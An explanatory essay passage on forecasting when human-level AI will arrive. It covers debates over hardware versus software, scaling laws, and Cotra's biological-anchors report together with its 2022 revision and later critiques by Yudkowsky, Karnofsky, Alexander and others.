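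Moravec judged minds by what they do. Kasparov reported an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while its builders insisted that it had none. Moravec expected engineers to be the last to recognise a mind in a machine whose workings they knew. Searle would say that Kasparov was mistaken.

Predicting the date of human-level AI does not require settling this dispute. The definition of human-level AI covers only the work a system can do, and Searle explicitly allowed that computers might do everything Kurzweil expected. His objection matters much more for Kurzweil's proposal that people should move their minds into computers, since someone who did so might not survive.

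### Does software improve too?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, thought Kurzweil and Moravec were ignoring the state of software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, he described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until they use up the gain. He admitted this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases, but he argued that the core techniques for writing software had not kept up with the hardware.

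Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because large programs are unwieldy by nature. In the same Edge essay, he called this the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of people like Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome the problem without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. In a follow-up, *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) also denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

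Kurzweil disputed the claim that software had made no progress. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he also argued that imitating the brain need not make programs much more complex or brittle than they already were. The better part of his answer drew on his own field, pattern recognition, where programs learn from examples. Lanier's complaint applies mainly to programs that people write line by line. In a program that learns, the part people write can stay fairly short even when the learned part is enormous.

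### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's software forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. Kurzweil expected to get the software by studying the brain with ever better scanners. Allen and Greaves replied that every advance in neuroscience uncovers more detail to explain, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They called this the complexity brake.

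AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Understanding the brain in detail by then would require scientific progress, which is irregular, to speed up massively. Copying a brain would require knowing how its parts behave, even with a perfect scan. As for building an equivalent from scratch, they thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

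AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge these claims about speed. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, a researcher can't say whether 2045 is too early without some measure of both. AI Impacts also noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its details suggest, because it has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. Moravec had argued similarly in 1998 that because people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, the brain must consist largely of regular structures that experience then shapes. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which comes to 100 trillion bytes for an adult brain. That is two million times Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome, so nearly all of it must come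 from somewhere other than the genome.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) had already objected that individual neurons differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. He also complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for any particular date beyond a general appeal to exponential growth. I think Myers is right about what the genome argument proves. A short genome suggests that the rules for growing and training a brain may be fairly simple, but a scientist could have the whole genome and still not know the rules.

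Kurzweil repeated that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, and added that the brain isn't infinitely complex. Both statements can be true even if the necessary understanding is still a century away. A forecaster can turn a doubling time into a date only by knowing how much more knowledge is needed, and nobody has a figure for that like the ones Moravec and Carlsmith produced for the brain's computing power.

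### Exponential effort, linear gains

Even where hardware clearly helps, it may help less and less. In chess, for example, suppose a player has eight reasonable moves in every position. Looking one move ahead means examining 8 positions, two moves ahead 64, and three moves ahead 512. A computer that is eight times faster can therefore look only one move further in the same time, and another eightfold speedup adds only one more move.

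In Moravec's chart of computer chess, ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. The average gain was about 270 rating points for each tenfold increase in search, or about 80 for each doubling. Search contributed less than this, because Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, better ways of scoring positions, and stored openings and endings.

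In a 2018 post on Princeton's CITP blog, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at the university, used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones at an ever faster rate. He showed that computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, although both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine that is twice as intelligent will be only slightly better at designing its successor.

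Felten put this into an equation. If the rate at which intelligence improves is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know. He thought people who expect an intelligence explosion should have to explain why machine design doesn't work this way.

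One weakness is the choice of scale. Chess ratings are defined so that a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91 percent, or odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The rise from 800 to 2700 is a straight line in rating points, but it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by more than 50,000. Someone who measured chess skill by odds would see exponential growth from the same games. Nobody has a natural scale for general intelligence, so it isn't clear what a "linear" gain in it would mean.

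Diminishing returns are also less of a problem for predicting when machines reach human level than for predicting what happens afterwards. A rating that rises steadily will pass any fixed human rating, as it did in chess in 1997. In his reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil conceded that it can take exponential growth in computing to get linear gains in what computers achieve. His forecast can still hold as long as the exponential growth continues. But if doublings take twice as long, progress from hardware becomes half as fast, so the slowdown since 2000 matters more than it would if each doubling of computing power also doubled the useful result.

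### The bitter lesson

Duch had written that Go would be much harder than chess, since it depends less on searching through moves. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on millions of games it played against versions of itself.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error with rewards), argued that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin." He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress stalls. Eventually computers become cheap enough for someone to overtake these researchers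 with search or learning on a much larger scale.

Sutton agreed with Moravec that computing power drives progress, but he argued more specifically that researchers should choose methods that keep improving as computers get faster, because extra computing does little for a program that can't use it. The record of Japan's fifth-generation machines is consistent with this, since they ran logical inferences faster without becoming much more intelligent.

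Image recognition is a better test of whether more computing power causes advances in AI than anything Moravec had. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional neural network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns, to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs. The training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. The network's top five guesses missed the correct object in 15 percent of photographs, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up in that year's competition.

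The central idea was over twenty years old, but the hardware to use it on this scale was new. The collection of labelled photographs was also new, and the team had added several technical improvements. Computing power was necessary for the result, as Moravec's theory predicts, but the photographs and improvements also contributed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's essay within days. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the winning method had human knowledge built into it. Sutton's examples are also all successes, chosen in hindsight. He leaves out the general methods that used plenty of computation and achieved little, so a researcher can't use his essay to tell in advance which method will work.

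Moravec was right about the importance of computing power, but he dismissed neural networks, the method that later made the best use of it. Replying to the commentaries in 1998, he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots. He thought the brain had to use masses of slow components, whereas robots had fast processors.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's evidence came from history. Scaling laws turned it into something researchers could measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they trained many language models of different sizes and recorded how well each predicted the next token of a text. They scored the models by their loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When they divided training computation sensibly between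 a larger model and more text, the loss followed a simple rule:

loss = (constant ÷ training computation)^0.05

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11 percent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

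loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly what a person will write next.

Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as much computation, divided equally between a larger model and more text, N and D each grow 3.2-fold and the loss falls to about 1.86. The total loss falls by less than 4 percent, although the part above the 1.69 floor falls by 29 percent. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got different constants,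 but their version still shows diminishing returns.

The models became far more useful as the loss slowly fell, even though these returns look terrible. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can reduce the loss further only by getting harder things right, such as the next step of a calculation or the name of the murderer in a detective story. Some of the most valuable abilities may therefore account for a tiny part of the total loss. Developers can use the formula to predict the loss quite accurately, but not to predict which abilities will appear at which loss, so nobody can read the date of human-level AI directly from it.

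By 2025, the limited supply of good text and new uses for computation had complicated the picture. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used more computation for extra training by trial and error and for writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy on a mathematics test rises in roughly a straight line as the computation used for either grows exponentially.

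The same pattern appeared in chess. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two charts in 2025 and found that, to produce the same gain, the extra training needed about twice as many orders of magnitude more computing power as the reasoning did. Sutskever, who had gone on to co-found OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers.

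In 2026 the formula is still a good description of what happens when a developer trains a larger model on more text, and Sutskever's remark doesn't mean that it has failed. But it covers only part of how companies now improve their models, and researchers have published much less about how the other parts scale.

### The objections after deep learning

Lanier's objection is now much weaker. The programs that train language models are small compared with an operating system, and nearly all the complexity is in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Better hardware improves those numbers, so in this area software does improve with hardware. His worry about reliability remains more justified, because engineers can't inspect a trained model line by line to find out why it made a mistake.

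Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience. Researchers still can't work out the brain's methods from scans, and their trouble in simulating even a worm with 302 neurons supports the idea of a complexity brake. But deep learning took another route that Allen and Greaves had considered, building something from scratch, and borrowed only a few general ideas from the brain. Kurzweil's forecast for AI may still turn out roughly right, but he was wrong about where the software would come from.

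In his exchange with Moravec, Hanson suggested that knowledge might be a separate bottleneck from computing power. For a language model the two are closely connected, because training uses computing power to turn text into knowledge. But the text came from billions of people writing online, which no curve of computing prices predicted. A researcher in 1998 with today's chips but without today's archive of internet text would have had far less to train on.

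McCarthy's belief that AI needed new ideas is the hardest to assess. Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Deep learning did need new ideas, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. But researchers found many of them by experimenting on fast computers, as Moravec had expected in 1976. Researchers still don't know how many more ideas human-level AI needs, and they can't work that out from a scaling law fitted to one method.

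### When the hardware is waiting for the software

If software turns out to be the bottleneck, human-level AI would arrive late but spread quickly, because hardware would have become cheap by then. People often call this a hardware overhang. Suppose that $1,000 buys enough computing power for human-level AI in some year, but nobody finds the right program for another twenty years. At Epoch's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, computing becomes about 3,500 times cheaper in the meantime. The same $1,000 could then run about 3,500 copies of the first working program, or fewer copies that work much faster than people. Shulman and Sandberg reached this conclusion in their 2010 paper on a software-limited singularity.

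If hardware is the bottleneck, human-level AI arrives before it costs as little to run as a human researcher. In Moravec's model, the ten researchers with supercomputers get human-level AI in year 14, when running it costs $10 million a year. That cost has to halve between six and seven times to reach $100,000, the cost of a researcher. In that case AI arrives early, but the rest of the economy has years to adjust.

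In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed in the commentaries that a reprogrammable chip costing $20 could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors. An engineer could therefore add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000, and use it for more than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" programming. By Moravec's estimate, Clemmensen's machine would have had about a thirtieth of the brain's power. Whatever its true power, people with access to such hardware still didn't know what software to run on it.

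Deep learning can produce an overhang even when hardware is the bottleneck, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A cluster that could train Chinchilla in 100 days would perform about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running the finished model takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so at the same efficiency the cluster could run nearly 50,000 copies, each producing ten tokens a second. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when running models than when training them, which would reduce the number of copies. Still, whoever trains the first human-level model this way will probably be able to run thousands of copies at once.

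How fast those copies spread beyond their developer depends on how many chips are free. Chips can be scarce even when the price per operation is low, and in the shortage of 2026 customers were already struggling to rent them. The owner of a human-level program would have to outbid those customers or wait for new factories. If the program could do the work of a well-paid employee, its owner could pay much more than most other customers, so chips would probably move quickly to the new use and rents would rise.

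## What happened when forecasters turned to the computation needed for training?

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the cost of a machine that runs as fast as a human brain. But a five-year-old's brain runs about as fast as an adult's, and a five-year-old can't design chips. The adult has learned more, and learning also takes computation. Deep learning models get their abilities from training, so by 2020 some forecasters were asking when anyone could afford the training computation, which is the total number of operations needed to create a model with human abilities.

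### Thirty years at brain speed

The older forecasts left out the computation needed for training. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty, since thirty years is roughly 950 million seconds. A machine that ran at the same speed and learned as efficiently as a person would also need thirty years to train. To finish in 100 days, its builder would need about 110 such machines.

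Companies have since trained models using far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In the table below, the figures for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and Meta published its own for Llama.

| Model | Year | Training computation, FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
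| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

GPT-4's training used twenty times the computation estimated for a human upbringing, but the model still couldn't do most people's jobs. Perhaps machine learning uses computation less efficiently than a brain does, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the brain. A human lifetime may also be the wrong comparison, because a baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

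### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) was the most influential attempt to estimate the training computation. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also funded Carlsmith's study of the brain. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who discuss her report treat this as interchangeable with human-level AI, though the two aren't quite the same.

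Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She had no direct way to find out, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain performs during their upbringing, 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems performed during the evolution that led to humans. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals, nearly all of them tiny worms, were alive at any time and that each averaged 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

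For the genome anchor, Ajeya Cotra assumed a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. In natural selection, a genome's fitness becomes clear only after an animal has lived with it for years, so each piece of training data also takes years to collect.

The remaining anchors, which are given most of the weight, describe a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, with about 300 trillion parameters and trained on about 22 trillion data points. Training would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at six operations per parameter for each data point, the rule that gives Chinchilla's total, if the network can learn something from each second of experience. Some skills might require more experience for each data point. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but the results of a decision about running a company might take months to appear. Cotra called this interval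 the effective horizon length, and the training computation rises in proportion to it.

| Anchor | Experience per data point | Training computation, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | about 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | about 10³⁶ | 15% |
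| Genome | years | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These are rounded central values, and Cotra spread each anchor over several orders of magnitude. The figures for neural networks come from multiplying 4 × 10²⁸ by the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, the anchors together get 90 percent of the weight, and the other 10 percent covers the possibility that all of them are far too low.

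The weights are Cotra's personal judgements. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. If six witnesses gave wildly different accounts of one event, an investigator would normally try to find out who was wrong before averaging the accounts.

### From operations to a date

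Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She made three assumptions:

- In 2020 a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, and this amount would double every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two and a half years.
- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

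On her central estimates, training human-level AI would take about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ or so that GPT-3 took. By 2045 algorithms would have improved by ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, so 10³² FLOP would be enough. Hardware would also have improved about a thousandfold, so a dollar would buy 10²⁰ FLOP and the training run would cost about $1 trillion. Somebody could pay for it by then, because ten doublings would also have raised spending from $1 billion to about $1 trillion.

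The cap on spending would make the date slightly later, and the full calculation, which includes the anchors at both extremes, gives a somewhat later date. Cotra's median was about 2050. In his blog review *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) gives her probabilities as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Moravec expected cheaper hardware alone to close the gap. In the sketch above, cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets each supply ten doublings.

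### The revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years, to 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 percent.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable system might be enough. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including most scientific research. Now she thought it might be enough to automate AI research, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. Programming also suits short training horizons, because there is an enormous amount of code to learn from and a model can quickly test whether a program works. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one cuts the computation required a thousandfold, which is equivalent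 to about eight years of growth at the rates she had assumed.

She also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. That is a little over three doublings, or about eight years of progress in hardware at her rate. And she expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research than a simple trend would suggest, which would speed up progress in both hardware and algorithms.

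The Chinchilla results pushed the forecast the other way, to a later date. They meant that a large model should train on much more data than Cotra had assumed, and because she had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, more data required more computation. One reader objected that Hoffmann's team had found a more efficient way to train models, and that such a discovery can't make AI harder to build. Another answered that it can in Cotra's framework, if the number of parameters is fixed. The first reader then asked why anyone would fix it. Developers choose a model's size to get the best result for their money, and don't need to match the brain.

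Newer data suggested that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year, instead of every two and a half years as Cotra had assumed in 2020. She didn't mention this, and a reader asked about it in the comments.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, thought that choosing better numbers couldn't fix the approach. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through invented conversations with past forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988.

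He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the available computing power, but has trouble even measuring the knowledge and knows almost nothing about the power required. A forecaster who is missing any one of the three can't reliably predict the date.

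Yudkowsky argued that biology can't be used to estimate how much computation training will need, because brains and engineers use computation in completely different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to draw a conclusion from the number of operations a brain performs.

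He was also confident that people could build a mind with fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a parallel machine can't do a thousand steps at once if each depends on the last. This is a decent reason to think that a skilled designer would need fewer operations than the brain uses. It is a weaker reason to call the brain's figure irrelevant, because forecasters can still learn something from an amount that is certainly enough.

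Yudkowsky also argued from precedent. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for around 2010 and is wrong. An unnamed forecaster in 2006 counts the operations performed by evolution, gets 10⁴³, and predicts a date that Yudkowsky considers much too far away. Open Philanthropy then predicts a date thirty years away, which fits "Platt's law". This half-serious rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after the forecast is made.

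The example of Moravec is unfair, because the only part of his forecast due by 2010 was the hardware, and that arrived on time.

### An upper bound or a best guess?

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra had estimated when people could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, training a brain-sized network, but she hadn't claimed that they would build it that way. Karnofsky read her date as a soft upper bound, because by then somebody would probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one.

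Karnofsky defended the evolution anchor by arguing that if people can use computation at least as cleverly as natural selection did, 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough, however different their methods are. A reader countered that such a large bound is useless for setting a date. Karnofsky answered that on Cotra's assumptions, even the evolution anchor gives about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century.

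Yudkowsky's best answer to the upper-bound argument was that the bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, at about what people might expect from a GPT-4. That clear prediction now looks wrong. Developers did add new kinds of training, but the models they trained kept the same basic design and have continued to improve well past GPT-4.

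Karnofsky also disputed the precedents. He accepted, too generously, that Moravec had predicted AI for 2010 to 2020, and still found this impressive for 1988, when most people thought human-level AI was far off. His own median was around 2060. He doubted Platt's law as well. A reader fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it pointed more than thirty years ahead, though the median was 25 years ahead when dates beyond 2100 were left out.

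Cotra expected the calculation to be too optimistic for the next few years and too pessimistic for the distant future, so on balance she treated the resulting date of 2050 as a rough central estimate. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, that estimate will have been almost twenty years too late, which is a real error, although 2050 would still be correct as an upper bound.

### The inputs after five years

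By February 2026, most people in the debate were giving dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That month, Alexander (2026) returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the speed of algorithmic progress. She had assumed algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200 percent a year, or a threefold improvement.

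Her forecasts of spending and hardware were close. She expected $1 billion to buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Some of this was luck, because a tenfold error in her 2020 starting price offset other errors, including in how much the training runs would cost. But few people in 2020 expected that within five years a single model would use over a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3.

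Cotra had based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, the program that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had built to recognise objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two and a half years, because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than on a broad goal. Alexander explains that later research suggested the opposite. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the hardest tasks still had plenty.

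Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned the warning in an early critique, but mainly objected that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also expected faster algorithmic progress. He noted that Cotra had used single values for her growth rates instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was.

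The table below shows how much each growth rate matters. It starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of physical computation in 2025 and keeps the target of 10³⁵ FLOP. Effective computation means physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year on Epoch's figures, as Alexander gives them. Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending imply growth of about 1.9-fold a year after 2025.

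| Rates used | Effective computation in 2025, FLOP | Growth per year after 2025 | Year it reaches 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 times | 2045 |
| Cotra's, but algorithms improve as in the AlexNet study | 7 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 times | 2039 |
| Epoch's for physical computation, Cotra's for algorithms | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 times | 2036 |
| Cotra's for physical computation, Epoch's for algorithms | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 times | 2033 |
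| Epoch's for both | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 10.7 times | 2031 |

By 2025 the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress had grown to a factor of about 60, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Correcting that error alone moves the forecast from 2045 to 2033, which supports Alexander's view that this one input caused most of the forecast's error. Six of those twelve years come from Cotra's decision to assume a slower rate than the measured one, and the other six come from the difference between the AlexNet study and Epoch's later estimate.

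The last row is too optimistic because it assumes growth can continue at the recent pace. John Crox (2025) calculated in *Takeoff speeds update* that by around 2030 a company would need to spend several hundred billion dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. He therefore assumed growth would slow.

Alexander relied on Crox for the comparison but got one figure wrong. He wrote that Cotra and the researcher Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year. But 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. Crox puts the rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5, which matches Cotra's assumptions, so the forecasters were further off than Alexander suggests.

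### A date that needed a second correction

Alexander also reports that Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030, in line with current opinion. But by Crox's own account, Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to change the assumption about how much computation that automation requires.

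Davidson had estimated the training requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms, partly on biological grounds. Crox instead based his estimate on what AI could already do. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and assumed that full automation would take a certain multiple of their effective computation. This gave 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure. The new estimate is also quite uncertain because it depends on the 2.5 percent guess. Crox put the range at 1 to 10 percent and admitted that the guess was hard to support with evidence.

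Alexander was less critical of the anchors. He found that the extreme ones cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, would get nearly the same date. He thought the short-horizon anchor had already failed. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found that models could complete tasks that take people hours, but these models still weren't human-level.

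METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a model needs in training before it can learn from the outcome. Developers trained these models mostly to predict the next word, with an effective horizon of about a second, yet the models can complete tasks that take hours, which favours the short-horizon anchor. At Epoch's rates, effective computation passes 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly where that anchor lies, in about 2026, so it is too early to rule the anchor out.

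### The missing starting point

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay, found a flaw that Alexander had never heard anyone mention. Alexander thought it important enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

Cotra's forecast depended on how much less efficient machine-learning algorithms were than the brain in 2020, which she estimated at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. According to Schneider-Joseph, she based this on comparisons such as a dialysis machine with a kidney, a solar panel with a leaf, and the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip with that of a brain. Most of these have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so someone using the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would get almost the same answer.

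The model starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020, so its requirement could be wrong if the estimate describes the algorithms of some other year. At Cotra's own rate, twenty years of progress is a factor of 256, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is nearly as large as the entire estimated gap between machines and the brain. At Epoch's rate, it is nine and a half orders of magnitude. The error could therefore be far larger than the choice of anchor would explain. Correcting the growth rate doesn't fix this, because a mistake about the starting year matters more when algorithms improve faster.

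### Wrong input or wrong method?

A writer on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander was too forgiving. The writer accepted that rough estimates can work well. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this works only if each guess has some connection to the truth. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the process that produced them has lost that connection, and the writer thought it had, because one anchor was made up almost entirely of computation by worms.

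Alexander's reply would be that the worms hardly affected the median. The critic compared this defence to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent but also gives a 10 percent chance to the Second Coming and another 10 percent to a visit from helpful aliens. These may cancel out, but anyone who read the forecast would start to wonder about the rest of it. (Alexander's essay makes the worms look worse than they were by giving the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.)

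The critic also pointed to models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. The critic thought these models had changed how AI improves with scale, which was the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned about, even if they weren't quite a new paradigm. Alexander saw them as a small deviation from a smooth trend. Other readers agreed with Alexander, because long reasoning soon becomes expensive and can't replace many orders of magnitude of training computation.

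Another reader suggested that Cotra might have adjusted something else to reach a respectable date around 2050, whatever the algorithm study had found. She clearly had other inputs to adjust, since she listed several changes when she shortened her timelines in 2022 and none of them revised her original algorithmic trend. Alexander doubted the reader's explanation because Cotra had used practically the only suitable study. The evidence can't settle the question, though the tenfold error in the price of computing suggests that a determined reviewer could have shortened the forecast in 2020 without changing its assumptions about algorithms.

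On balance, a wrong input explains most of the twenty years, but the method made that mistake easy to make. Cotra put great effort into the anchors, although a tenfold error in them moves the date by less than three years at her rates. The growth rate that received the least effort moved the date by twelve years. Moravec's forecasts had the same weakness.

Yudkowsky was right in his general warning. He had named algorithmic progress as one of two factors nobody could extrapolate, and it was the one whose extrapolation failed. He was much less accurate on the specifics, because he expected the gains from larger-scale training to dwindle, while Cotra correctly expected them to continue.

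Nobody can judge whether Cotra's biological anchors gave roughly the right requirement until someone builds transformative AI and works out how much effective computation it took. If it arrives around 2031 and takes something like 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms, the anchors were good and only the growth rates were wrong. If it takes 10³¹, her central estimate was ten thousand times too high, and the method would have given a date that was too late even with perfect growth rates.

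Forecasters have meanwhile kept the second half of Cotra's calculation and replaced the first. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, still estimates how much effective computation a milestone requires. Its milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The project sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, without using any estimate of the brain. This bases the forecast on existing systems, unlike Cotra's anchors. The forecasters still have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace an engineer.

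## How much of recent AI progress comes from cheaper hardware?

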